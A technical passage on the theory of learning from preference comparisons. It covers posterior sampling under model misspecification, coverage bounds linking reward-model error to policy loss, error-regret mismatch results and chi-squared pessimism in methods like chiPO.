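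If the learner's expected loss exceeds the benchmark's by at most $\epsilon$, the divergence between the two policies is at most of order $\sqrt\epsilon$. The bound is looser when the data cover the benchmark's responses poorly or when the loss function has little curvature. IPO's squared loss has more curvature than DPO's logistic loss, and IPO outperformed DPO in a small summarisation experiment.

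The weaker benchmark still requires a form of realizability, because the class must contain a single policy that is best for every pair. With the logistic loss, such a policy reproduces the log odds of every comparison as a difference of implicit rewards, as long as the policies can express those odds. Preferences must then follow a Bradley–Terry model whose reward the policy class can represent. Agarwal and colleagues also prove a version of the result for classes that satisfy the assumption approximately. With responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ and a single feature, the exact assumption fails, because the best slope is 1 for $a$–$b$, 0.4 for $a$–$c$ and $-0.2$ for $b$–$c$.

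## Posterior sampling when no model in the class is true

The methods in the last section mostly fit a single reward function to a fixed set of comparisons. A posterior sampler instead uses random draws from its posterior to choose what to compare next. When no model in the class is true, the posterior may converge to a model that ranks a poor response highest, or it may never converge.

### Drawing a model and acting on it

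Write $\rho_0$ for the prior distribution over reward functions, and let $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ be the winner and loser of comparison $i$, made in context $x_i$. Before round $t$, the posterior probability of a reward function $r$ is

$$\rho_t(r) \;\propto\; \rho_0(r)\prod_{i<t}\Phi\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

In posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, the learner draws one reward function from the posterior and acts on it. The learner therefore occasionally tries responses that are best under only a few plausible reward functions, so it needs no separate rule for exploration.

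To choose the two responses for a duel, Wu and Sun draw one model per round and pair a response from its best policy with one from the previous round's policy. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, draw two models independently and pair the best response under each.

Wu and Sun also reduce the number of comparisons that need annotation. Their learner draws pairs of reward functions from the posterior and requests a comparison only if, on average, the two differ about the reward difference by more than a threshold. This works well if the posterior is uncertain whenever the learner might be wrong, but under misspecification the posterior can concentrate on a false model.

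### What the guarantees assume

Wu and Sun bound Bayesian regret under the assumption that the true model is drawn from the learner's prior. With a suitable threshold, their bound is of order $\sqrt T$, multiplied by the inverse-slope constant $\kappa$ and by measures of the size of the class.

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, make the role of this assumption especially clear. Let $V(f,\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ when model $f$ is true. Let $f^*$ be the true model, with optimal policy $\pi^*$, and let $f_t$ be the sampled model, with optimal policy $\pi_t$. If the prior generates the truth, then $f_t$ and $f^*$ have the same distribution given the history, so $V(f_t,\pi_t)$ and $V(f^*,\pi^*)$ have the same mean. Hence

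$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(f^*,\pi^*) - V(f^*,\pi_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[V(f_t,\pi_t) - V(f^*,\pi_t)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the regret of the sampled policy, and the right-hand side is how much the sampled model overestimates that policy's value. Since the learner follows the policy, it collects data that can correct the error.

Without realizability, the equality can fail. A model may be exactly right about the policy it recommends and wrong about a better one. The right-hand side is then zero while the regret is positive, and the data the learner collects show no sign of the error.

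Feng and Fu's learner uses functions that predict the total future reward of each action. They assume that the class contains every model the prior can generate. They also enlarge the class to include every average that a posterior could produce, and assume that the enlarged class is closed under the Bellman equation, which computes the value of one step from that of the next. Their regret bound is of order $\sqrt T$ if the enlarged class is simple enough, but they note that even a finite class can become so large that the bound grows in proportion to $T$. They leave cases where the closure assumption fails to future work.

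Li and colleagues prove a bound of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, for any fixed reward that is bounded and linear in $d$ known features, rather than an average over true models. The true reward therefore need not be drawn from the prior, but it must still be linear, and the comparisons must follow a Bradley–Terry model.

### Two models and two responses

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* analyses posterior sampling when no model is true, in the simplest case of two arms and two models. Its main examples have Gaussian reward noise. The version below applies its classification to duels.

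In each round, the learner chooses response $a$ or response $b$ and compares it with a fixed reference answer. The true win probabilities against the reference are $p_a$ and $p_b$. Model $A$ predicts $A_a$ and $A_b$ and recommends $a$, while model $B$ predicts $B_a$ and $B_b$ and recommends $b$. If the posterior probability of $A$ is $w$, the learner plays $a$ with probability $w$. Each outcome changes the log odds $S = \log\frac{w}{1-w}$ by the log of the ratio of the two models' likelihoods. When the learner plays $a$, the average change is

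$$\Delta_a = p_a\log\frac{A_a}{B_a} + (1-p_a)\log\frac{1-A_a}{1-B_a},$$

and $\Delta_b$ is the corresponding average for $b$. A positive drift means that comparisons of that response favour $A$.

Suppose $a$ is truly better than $b$, by $g = p_a - p_b$. The reference takes part in every duel, so regret includes only the win probability lost through the learner's own choice.

| Regime | Drifts | Long-run beliefs | Long-run regret per round |
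|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | $\Delta_a > 0 > \Delta_b$ | Settle on $A$ or $B$, by chance | 0 or $g$ |
| Uniform dominance | Same sign | Settle on the favoured model | 0 if it is $A$, $g$ if it is $B$ |
| Self-defeating | $\Delta_a < 0 < \Delta_b$ | Never settle | $(1-\alpha)g$ |

In the last row, $\alpha$ is the long-run share of rounds in which the learner plays $a$.

The regret in the first two regimes follows from how fast beliefs settle. Once beliefs are heading towards $A$, the log odds of $A$ rise by about $\Delta_a$ per round, so the probability of playing $b$ shrinks exponentially. The learner then plays $b$ only finitely often, and total regret stays bounded. If beliefs settle on $B$, the learner plays $b$ and loses $g$ in all but finitely many rounds.

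The paper's two-arm results list zero regret under uniform dominance. This assumes that the dominant model recommends the better arm, which may not be true. The paper's more general formula for larger classes includes the loss when the dominant model recommends a worse arm.

In the self-defeating regime, the log odds keep returning to the same range, so their average change per round must tend to zero. Therefore $\alpha\Delta_a + (1-\alpha)\Delta_b = 0$, and

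$$\alpha = \frac{\Delta_b}{\Delta_b - \Delta_a}.$$

The paper defines $\alpha$ as the long-run average of the posterior probability of $A$. The formula gives $\alpha$ without requiring the whole distribution of beliefs.

The table below gives an invented example of each regime. Each pair of probabilities is for $a$ and then $b$.

| Example | Model $A$ | Model $B$ | Truth | $\Delta_a$ | $\Delta_b$ |
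|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.309 | −0.192 |
| Dominance | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.55 | −0.291 | −0.129 |
| Oscillation | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.95 | 0.78, 0.65 | −0.046 | 0.174 |

With a single reference answer, Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce all these predictions, so the only error is that neither of the two models in the class is true.

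In the dominance example, $B$ fits better whichever response the learner plays. Its predictions are off by at most ten percentage points, but it ranks the worse response higher, so the learner loses 0.05 per round.

The linear regret in these examples is avoidable, because a learner with two responses and one context could ignore both models and estimate two win rates. The earlier lower bounds, by contrast, rely on many responses or many contexts.

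### Lock-in

In the lock-in example, model $B$ correctly predicts that $b$ wins 60% of the time, but it predicts that $a$ wins 40% of the time when the true rate is 80%. Once the learner mostly plays $b$, the odds in favour of $B$ grow by a factor of about 1.2 per duel. After 100 such duels they have typically grown about 200-million-fold, and the learner practically never tries $a$ again. It then loses 0.2 per round. Testing $B$ on the comparisons the learner now collects would reveal no error.

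The outcome depends on chance early in the run. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* shows that the probability $u(s)$ of settling on $A$ from log odds $s$ satisfies

$$u(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[u(s+Z)\big],$$

where $Z$ is the random change in the next round, and $u$ tends to 0 and 1 at the two extremes. Solving this approximately for the example gives about 0.7 from an even prior. The learner therefore settles on the worse response in about three runs out of ten.

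An appendix of the paper gives a different formula for this probability, $-\Delta_b/(\Delta_a-\Delta_b)$, which would be 0.38 here. That cannot be right in general, because under it stronger evidence for $B$ would make the learner more likely to settle on $A$. The formula instead gives the posterior probability of $A$ at which the average change in beliefs is zero. Above 0.38, beliefs tend to move towards $A$, and below it, towards $B$.

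Given this threshold, forced exploration would prevent lock-in on $B$ only if the learner played $a$ in more than 38% of rounds even when it believed $B$. If it kept exploring both responses at that rate after its beliefs had moved to $A$, it would play $b$ 38% of the time and lose about 0.077 per round. Ordinary posterior sampling loses about 0.06 per round on average over runs, although any single run ends up losing either nothing or 0.2. In this example, it would be better to alternate the two responses for a while and then follow the posterior. The average drift is positive under equal sampling, so the learner would probably settle on $A$. In the dominance example, the same plan would only make it settle on the wrong model faster.

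### Endless oscillation

In the oscillation example, each model's posterior probability falls when the learner follows it. Response $a$ wins 78% of the time, which is closer to $B$'s prediction of 70% than to $A$'s prediction of 90%. Response $b$ wins only 65% of the time, but $B$ predicts 95%, so each loss by $b$ multiplies the odds in favour of $A$ by 14.

The formula gives $\alpha = 0.174/0.220 \approx 0.79$. The learner therefore plays the better response about 79% of the time and loses $0.21 \times 0.13 \approx 0.027$ per round, no matter how much data it collects.

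$B$'s predictions are closer to the truth than $A$'s for both responses, with absolute errors of 0.08 and 0.30 compared with 0.12 and 0.35. A learner that updated its beliefs by squared error instead of likelihood would therefore converge on $B$, play $b$ in almost every round and lose 0.13 per round, nearly five times as much as the oscillating learner. The oscillating learner does better only because the logarithmic loss penalises $B$ heavily for its overconfidence about $b$.

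The share $\alpha$ does not depend on posterior sampling, because the derivation uses only the two drifts and the fact that the log odds do not diverge. A learner that always played the response with the higher expected reward under the posterior would also play $a$ 79% of the time, as long as it switched responses when its beliefs moved far enough. The paper also notes that the regime depends on the models and the truth, while the decision rule affects how beliefs are distributed within it.

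In the paper's example of a monopolist setting a price, a common kind of error can cause oscillation. The seller considers two demand models. A high price is best under one and a low price under the other, and both underestimate how strongly buyers react to price. At the high price, sales can fall below what both models predict, which favours the model with lower demand and hence the low price. At the low price, sales can exceed both predictions, which favours the high price. If both models instead overestimate the reaction, oscillation is impossible and the seller settles on one price.

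Wu and Sun's rule for saving comparisons could turn such oscillation into lock-in. If a learner applied the rule to duels against the fixed reference, a run of unusual outcomes would eventually bring the posterior so close to one model that two draws almost always agreed. The learner would then stop requesting comparisons, so its posterior would stop changing, and chance would determine which response it mostly played from then on.

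### Duels between the two responses

A reference answer gives the learner separate information about each response. It may seem safer to compare $a$ and $b$ directly, since only their order matters. Suppose that $a$ beats $b$ 55% of the time, that model $A$ predicts 95%, and that model $B$ predicts 45%. Model $A$ has the order right and $B$ has it wrong. The average change in log odds per duel is

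$$0.55\log\frac{0.95}{0.45} + 0.45\log\frac{0.05}{0.55} \approx -0.67.$$

The posterior therefore concentrates on $B$. Ten duels typically multiply the odds in favour of $B$ by about 800. Model $B$ is the pseudo-true model, and it fits better because its predicted win rate is off by 10 percentage points, while $A$'s is off by 40. A model with the right order would fit better than $B$ only if it predicted a win rate for $a$ below about 65%.

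If the learner draws two models independently, as Li and colleagues do, a real duel takes place only when the draws differ. Otherwise the learner compares a response with itself and learns nothing. As $B$ becomes more likely, real duels become rarer, and the posterior probability of $A$ falls slowly, roughly in proportion to $1/t$. By a rough calculation, there are about 20 real duels in a million rounds. In nearly all the other rounds the learner enters $b$ twice, with a best-response regret of 0.1 per round. More real duels would not help, because each one makes $B$ more likely on average.

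### Whether the theorems cover wins and losses

The classification assumes an even prior and log-likelihood ratios with a finite second moment. Duels satisfy the moment condition if neither model assigns any outcome probability zero, because the log ratio then takes only two finite values for each response. All the examples above meet this condition.

Some of the proofs need more than the stated assumptions. Those for the self-confirming and self-defeating regimes use the fact that Gaussian rewards can change the log odds by any amount in a single round. In the oscillation example, an outcome can only multiply the odds in favour of $A$ by $9/7$, $1/3$, $6/19$ or $14$. No product of these factors equals 1, so the odds never take the same value twice. The paper's proof of convergence to a single long-run distribution with a continuous density therefore does not apply to this example.

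The conclusions used here have simpler proofs that do cover duels:

- Under uniform dominance, the paper's own proof needs only a law of large numbers, which holds for binary outcomes.
- In the self-defeating regime, log odds far from the balance point move back by at least a fixed amount on average, and no single step is larger than $\log 14 \approx 2.6$ in the example. The log odds divided by the number of rounds therefore tend to zero, which is all that the formula for $\alpha$ requires.
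- In the self-confirming regime, a run of favourable outcomes can always carry the log odds far to one side, where the drift pushes them further out. They eventually leave the middle for good, and both limits have positive probability.

These arguments do not prove that, in the oscillating case, beliefs approach the same long-run distribution whatever the prior.

### Larger classes

For $M$ models, *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* replaces the two drifts with $M$ vectors, one for each model. Each vector gives the average change in all the log odds when the learner follows that model. Beliefs can balance among all the models only if some weighted average of the vectors is zero. Otherwise some models lose nearly all their probability, and the same analysis applies to the rest.

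If the entries of the vectors are independent random numbers, symmetric about zero, the probability that such a balance exists is $2^{1-M}$, or about 0.2% for ten models. The paper concludes that learners with large model classes will usually settle on one model or keep mixing a few. Real models share features and errors, so their drifts are unlikely to be independent, and the calculation is best treated as a rough guide. The theory also covers only finite classes, while the weights of a reward model vary continuously. Its general conditions for ergodicity again rely on rewards that vary continuously, so applying them to wins and losses would take further work.

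### Tempered posteriors

One proposed remedy is to give the data less weight by using a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, called the learning rate. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen studied this remedy in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017), using regression examples where the class contained the correct average relationship but had the wrong model of the noise. The ordinary posterior put much of its weight on needlessly complex models that predicted badly. This can happen because a mixture of poor models may predict better than the best single model. A small enough learning rate solved the problem, and Grünwald and van Ommen proposed a method for choosing it from the data.

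Their data did not depend on the learner's beliefs. In the two-model examples, tempering multiplies both drifts by $\eta$, which changes neither their signs nor the regime. In the oscillation example, $\eta$ cancels in the formula for $\alpha$. The learner switches between models more slowly but still loses 0.027 per round. In the direct duel between $a$ and $b$, the learner still settles on the model with the wrong order.

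Tempering makes the outcome of lock-in more predictable, because smaller steps reduce the influence of early luck, but whether that is an improvement depends on the prior. In the lock-in example with an even prior, tempering with a learning rate of 0.1 reduces the chance of settling on the worse response from about 30% to about 10%, by the same approximate method as before. The chance falls because the prior probability of $A$, one half, is above the threshold of 0.38. If the prior probability were 0.25, tempering would raise the chance from about 60% to over 90%.

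### The Feel-Good term

Li and colleagues change the posterior in another way. Besides a learning rate, they add a bonus, called the Feel-Good term, for models that promise high rewards. Each past round multiplies the weight of a reward function $r$ by

$$(\text{likelihood})^{\eta}\,\exp\Big(\mu\big[\max_{y} r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\Big),$$

where $y'$ is the response chosen by the other draw and $\mu$ sets the size of the bonus. A model thus gains weight if it claims that some response is much better than $y'$. The term makes the learner explore more. Li and colleagues cite a result of Zhang (2022) that ordinary Thompson sampling has suboptimal worst-case regret for linear rewards, even if the model is correct.

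The bonus can also break a lock-in. In duels against a reference, the reference answer takes the place of $y'$. A response's reward relative to the reference is then its log odds of winning, so in the lock-in example the highest such reward is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ under $A$ and $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ under $B$. With $\eta = 1$, the bonus adds about $0.44\mu$ to both drifts. Once $\mu$ exceeds about 0.43, both drifts are positive, and the learner always settles on $A$, the model that recommends the better response.

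In the oscillation example, $B$ predicts the higher value, 2.94 compared with 2.20, but the response it ranks highest is the worse one. Setting $\mu = 0.1$ cuts the share of rounds in which the learner plays $a$ from 79% to 45% and raises the regret from 0.027 to 0.071 per round. Once $\mu$ exceeds about 0.23, the learner settles on $B$ and incurs regret of 0.13 per round. Setting $\mu = 0.5$ would therefore remove the long-run regret in the lock-in example but maximize it in the oscillation example.

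The Feel-Good term favors optimistic models. This helps when the class contains the true model, because the data eventually contradict unjustified optimism. If every model is wrong, the most optimistic one may overrate the wrong response, and a large enough bonus then outweighs the evidence against that model.

### A wrong prior

A prior can be wrong even if the class contains the true model. The learner may, for instance, give the truth a very low prior probability. This is a milder problem than misspecification. Bayesian regret weights each possible truth by its prior probability, and expected regret is never negative in these problems, so for a finite class

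$$\text{regret when } r^* \text{ is true} \;\le\; \frac{\text{Bayesian regret}}{\rho_0(r^*)}.$$

A bound of order $\sqrt T$ on Bayesian regret therefore implies a bound of order $\sqrt T$ for any true reward with positive prior probability, but the constant may be very large. Suppose Bayesian regret is at most $10\sqrt T$ and the true reward has prior probability 0.001. The bound for that reward is then $10{,}000\sqrt T$. If regret can never exceed 1 per round, this bound is uninformative until $T$ exceeds 100 million.

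For linear rewards, Li and colleagues avoid dividing by a small prior probability. They require only that the log prior density not change too abruptly, which holds for a uniform or Gaussian prior.

In a correctly specified finite class, enough data will make up for a poor prior, as long as the prior does not rule out the true model. More data may not correct a poor prior in the lock-in example. Lowering the prior probability of $A$ from 0.5 to 0.25 roughly doubles the chance that the learner settles on the worse response, and after that, further comparisons only strengthen its belief in $B$.

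## From small fitting error to large policy loss

A duelling learner keeps collecting comparisons, which may reveal its mistakes. Many developers instead fit a reward model once, to a fixed dataset, and then train a policy to produce responses that the model scores highly. Some of these responses may be rare in the dataset, and the model may be badly wrong about them. The possible loss depends on the model's average error and on how far the policy moves away from the data.

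### The coverage bound

Suppose that a reference policy $\pi_0$ produced both responses in every comparison. A shift in reward for each prompt is harmless, so the natural measure of error in the fitted reward $\hat r$ is the root-mean-square error $\xi$ on reward differences:

$$\xi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{a,b\sim\pi_0}\Big[\Big(\big(\hat r(x,a)-\hat r(x,b)\big)-\big(r^*(x,a)-r^*(x,b)\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

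The coverage of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\right].$$

It equals 1 for $\pi_0$ itself and grows as $\pi$ concentrates on responses that $\pi_0$ rarely produces. Despite the name, a high value means the data cover the policy poorly.

Let $e(x,a)$ be the error $\hat r(x,a) - r^*(x,a)$ minus its average over $\pi_0$'s responses to the same prompt. The mean square of $e$ under $\pi_0$ is $\xi^2/2$, because $a$ and $b$ are independent. For any policy $\pi$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

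$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big| = \left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}-1\Big)e\right]\right| \le \frac{\xi}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{C(\pi)-1}.$$

Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's average true reward and $\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}$ for the policy that maximises it. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ maximises the fitted reward, so $\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}$ can be better only through errors in the fit:

$$J(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}}[e] \le \frac{\xi}{\sqrt2}\Big(\sqrt{C(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}})-1}+\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)-1}\Big).$$

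The policy loss is therefore at most $\xi$ times the sum of the square roots of the two coverages. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) derives a bound of this form.

The derivation assumes that a true reward exists, but it holds regardless of why $\hat r$ is wrong. Realizability affects only the size of $\xi$. If preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model and the reward class contains the true reward, $\xi^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. If the class does not contain the true reward, more comparisons reduce $\xi$ only to the error of the pseudo-true reward.

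That error may exceed the error of the closest function in the class, because maximum likelihood minimises expected log loss rather than root-mean-square error. Suppose the link is logistic and all reward differences lie between $-B$ and $B$. An error of $d$ in a reward difference then raises the expected log loss by between $d^2/(2\kappa)$ and $d^2/8$, where $\kappa$ is the inverse-slope constant defined earlier. So the pseudo-true reward's root-mean-square error is at most $\sqrt\kappa/2$ times the smallest in the class. This factor is 1.1 at $B = 1$ and 6.1 at $B = 5$.

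### A costly error that the data hardly show

In an invented example, $\pi_0$ mostly produces ordinary responses with a true reward of 1, but with a total probability of 0.0001 it produces rare responses with a true reward of 0. The fitted reward is correct for the ordinary responses but slightly above 1 for the rare ones.

If the fitted reward is off by 1 on 0.0001 of responses, its root-mean-square error is 0.01 over single responses, or $\xi \approx 0.014$ over pairs. But a policy that maximises the fitted reward produces only these rare responses and loses 1, the entire range of the true reward. The policy's coverage is 10,000, so the coverage bound is exactly 1. This equals the actual loss, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

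Testing on held-out data would probably miss the problem. Among 10,000 held-out comparisons, about two would pair a rare response with an ordinary one. The error would lower the expected log-likelihood of the whole set by only about 0.2.

The loss also depends on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose the developer draws $n$ responses from $\pi_0$ and keeps the one with the highest fitted reward. This makes no response more than $n$ times as likely as it is under $\pi_0$, so the coverage is at most $n$. With $n = 16$, the bound falls to about 0.04. The actual loss is 0.0016, the chance that a rare response is among the sixteen.

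### When low training error is enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) calls the combination of low training error and high regret an error-regret mismatch. Lukas, a co-author, summarizes the theorems on the forum LessWrong. The theorems cover both multi-step tasks and the one-step case of a prompt and a response.

The paper measures error as the average absolute difference between fitted and true rewards under a data distribution $D$, divided by the range of the true reward. It scales regret so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. Given an error tolerance $\tau$ and a regret limit $L$, it calls $D$ safe if optimising any reward model with error at most $\tau$ always gives regret below $L$.

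If $D$ gives every response some probability, a small enough $\tau$ makes it safe, because no response can then have a large error. For a single prompt and a single response, the paper's sufficient condition reduces to

$$\tau < \frac{p_{\min}\,L}{\sqrt2},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely response. According to Lukas, the general condition is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$. With the $10^{94}$ possible responses of 20 tokens from the earlier calculation, a regret limit of 0.1 would require an average error below $10^{-95}$.

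The conclusion reverses when $\tau$ is fixed in advance. $D$ is then unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and uses only responses whose total probability under $D$ is below $\tau$, because a reward model can overrate those responses and stay within the tolerance. Lukas gives the example of a chatbot whose training data contain many refusals of dangerous requests but almost no harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could score such answers highly with almost no increase in training error.

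Choosing the data more carefully may not help. If there are at least $1/\tau$ bad policies and no two of them ever produce the same response to the same prompt, $D$ must give at least one of them a probability of at most $\tau$, so every data distribution is unsafe. At $\tau = 0.01$, a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer would be enough. For the case without a penalty, the paper also describes the safe distributions exactly with a set of linear inequalities, but computing these inequalities requires the true reward.

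These theorems allow the reward model to be any function, so the class they consider always contains the true reward. A small fixed fitting error can therefore coexist with a large policy loss even under realizability. Realizability helps because the error can keep falling as data accumulate, whereas the error of a misspecified class stops falling at a positive level. However, a small class may exclude the reward models that the negative results rely on. For example, a reward that is linear in a few features cannot overrate one rare style without also changing the rewards of many common responses. A developer who restricts the class to prevent such overrating accepts a larger error elsewhere.

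The definition of safety concerns the worst case, so a single bad reward model within the tolerance makes a distribution unsafe, even if training would never find that model. Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and leaves open how many failures in practice come from such models.

### What a penalty towards the reference policy changes

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. The paper proves a weaker positive result for this case. If $D$ covers every response and $\pi_0$ is not already optimal for the penalised true reward, a small enough error guarantees that the learned policy has lower regret than $\pi_0$, though the improvement may be slight.

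A weaker form of the negative result also holds. The distribution $D$ is unsafe if some deterministic policy with the worst possible regret uses only responses whose total probability under $D$ is at most $\tau/(1+c)$, where $c$ depends on the penalty, the task and the regret limit.

The example with rare responses shows how little protection a Kullback–Leibler penalty may give. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, then by the formula given earlier, the optimal policy produces rare responses 99% of the time when their fitted reward exceeds that of the ordinary ones by $13.8\beta$. The average absolute error is then $0.0001 \times (1 + 13.8\beta)$, so $c$ is about $13.8\beta$ here. At $\beta = 1$ the average error is only 0.0015. If the rare responses were ten times rarer, their fitted reward would have to be another $2.3\beta$ higher for the same effect, but their error would count only a tenth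 as much in the average.

Maximum likelihood would heavily penalise such a reward if the data contained an ordinary response beating a rare one, because the fitted model gives that outcome a probability of about one in a million. But in a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, there is an 82% chance that none of them pairs a rare response with an ordinary one.

A further theorem covers the standard procedure for language models, which fits a Bradley–Terry model and applies a Kullback–Leibler penalty. If $\pi_0$ gives some bad response a low enough probability for every prompt, then comparisons between responses from $\pi_0$ are unsafe, whichever prompts the developer chooses. Lukas expects language models to meet this condition because they put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

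### Errors that depend only on the prompt

Some misspecification does no harm if the learner fits differences between scores. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies datasets in which each prompt has several responses, each scored with a numerical reward such as a rating. Because the data contain scores rather than binary preferences, a learner can fit either the scores themselves or the differences between them.

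They replace realizability with a weaker assumption, which they call weak realizability:

$$r^*(x,a) = f^*(x,a) + b^*(x).$$

Only $f^*$ has to belong to the learner's class. The term $b^*$ may be any function of the prompt. It could capture, for instance, how generously people rate answers to easy questions. Like the prompt-only shifts discussed earlier, it cancels when the learner subtracts one response's score from another's for the same prompt.

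A learner that fits the scores directly can go wrong even with unlimited data. Lee and colleagues give an example with two equally common prompts and two responses, shown in the table with rewards scaled between 0 and 1.

| Prompt | Reward of $a_1$ | Reward of $a_2$ | Share of $a_1$ in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.875 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Hard | 0.125 | 0 | 75% |

Response $a_1$ is better by 0.125 on both prompts, but most of its scores come from the hard prompt. Its average score is 0.31, compared with 0.56 for $a_2$. The class contains two functions, neither of which depends on the prompt. The first gives each response its average score, and the second gives the correct difference of 0.125 between them. Direct regression selects the first function, which has a mean squared error of 0.105, compared with 0.281 for the second, and therefore picks the worse response to both prompts.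 Regression on differences finds the correct function as soon as one prompt in the data has scores for both responses.

For finite classes, Lee and colleagues' error bound for direct regression contains twice the squared misspecification level, while their bound for fitting differences has no such term. For linear classes, neither method is always better, because taking differences also discards information. In a simulation without the term $b^*$, direct regression had lower regret in every run that had at least some data on all responses. In another experiment, they fitted linear scorers to a language model's internal representations, using scores from three existing reward models. With 512 scored responses per prompt, fitting differences reduced regret by 10% to 24%.

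A Bradley–Terry learner gets the benefit of fitting differences automatically. Errors that depend on the response remain in both settings.

### A lower bound for every learner

Lee and colleagues also ask what is possible if even weak realizability fails. Let $\varepsilon$ be the misspecification level, here the root-mean-square distance from the true reward to the nearest member of a finite class $\mathcal F$ under the data distribution. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the dataset contains $N$ scores, and the coverage of the optimal policy is at most $C$. For every learner there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least

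$$\frac{\sqrt C}{48}\left(\varepsilon + R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log_2|\mathcal F|}{N}}\right).$$

The theorem requires $C \ge 2$, $N \ge C\log_2|\mathcal F|$ and $\varepsilon \le R_{\max}/\sqrt{32C}$. More data shrinks the second term but not the first. The bound applies to any method of turning data into a policy, including methods that never choose a function from $\mathcal F$.

The first term comes from prompts on which every function in $\mathcal F$ gives two responses the same reward. The true reward of the response that is rarer in the data is slightly higher or slightly lower than the other's, and which of these holds varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt. Because the rarer response makes up only a share $1/C$ of the data, its reward can differ from the prediction by $\sqrt{2C}\,\varepsilon$ while the average error stays at $\varepsilon$.

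With $C = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and a million scores, the difference is 0.14, and the construction spreads it over 4,300 prompts. The learner sees the rare response to each prompt about once, and a single binary score gives little information about a difference of 0.14. The proof gives an expected loss of at least 0.018 from the first term alone.

The number of prompts in the construction grows with $N$, so the theorem does not rule out that a learner eventually succeeds on a fixed, finite set of prompts. Lee and colleagues add that the forced loss is of the same order as the worst-case error, $\sqrt{2C}\,\varepsilon$. A learner whose class is accurate for every response, not just on average, can therefore have a smaller loss than the formula in $C$ and $\varepsilon$ would give.

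The theorem is about numerical rewards, but its construction uses binary scores, so the earlier reduction from duels to rewards extends it to comparisons with a linear link. The logistic link would need a separate proof.

### Pessimism

The coverage bound depends on the coverage of both $\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}$ and $\hat\pi$. The former is a property of the problem, but the latter depends on the learner and can be very large. Pessimistic methods control the latter by lowering a policy's estimated value when the data cover that policy poorly.

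Suppose the learner maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta\,C(\pi)$ instead of the fitted reward alone. Repeating the derivation of the coverage bound gives

$$J(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{\xi}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{C(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}})} + \beta\,C(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}) + \left[\frac{\xi}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)} - \beta\,C(\hat\pi)\right].$$

The bracket is at most $\xi^2/(8\beta)$ for any $\hat\pi$. With the best choice of $\beta$, the loss is at most $\xi\sqrt{2\,C(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}})}$, which no longer depends on the learned policy's coverage. The argument works for any policy in place of $\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}$, so if the data cover the optimal policy poorly, the learner can still compete with the best policy that they cover well. Theorists call this a single-policy coverage guarantee.

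Up to constants, $C(\pi)$ is the chi-squared divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_0$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence grows much more slowly. For the policy that produces only rare responses, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 9.2, while the coverage $C(\pi)$ is 10,000.

Huang and colleagues build the chi-squared penalty into DPO. Their method, $\chi$PO, replaces the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward with $\phi(z) = z + \log z$, so that the implicit reward becomes

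$$\hat r(x,a) = \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\right).$$

This corresponds to penalising both divergences at once. The chi-squared part provides the pessimism. The logarithm is needed because the optimal policy under a pure chi-squared penalty may give some responses zero probability, and their rewards could not then be recovered from the policy.

If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the optimal policy under this mixed penalty raises the probability of any response by a factor of at most about $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$. Under a Kullback–Leibler penalty, the factor can be as large as $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. In the example with rare responses, where $\beta = 1$ and the fitted advantage is 13.8, the policy produces rare responses about 0.12% of the time under the mixed penalty, compared with 99% under the Kullback–Leibler penalty.

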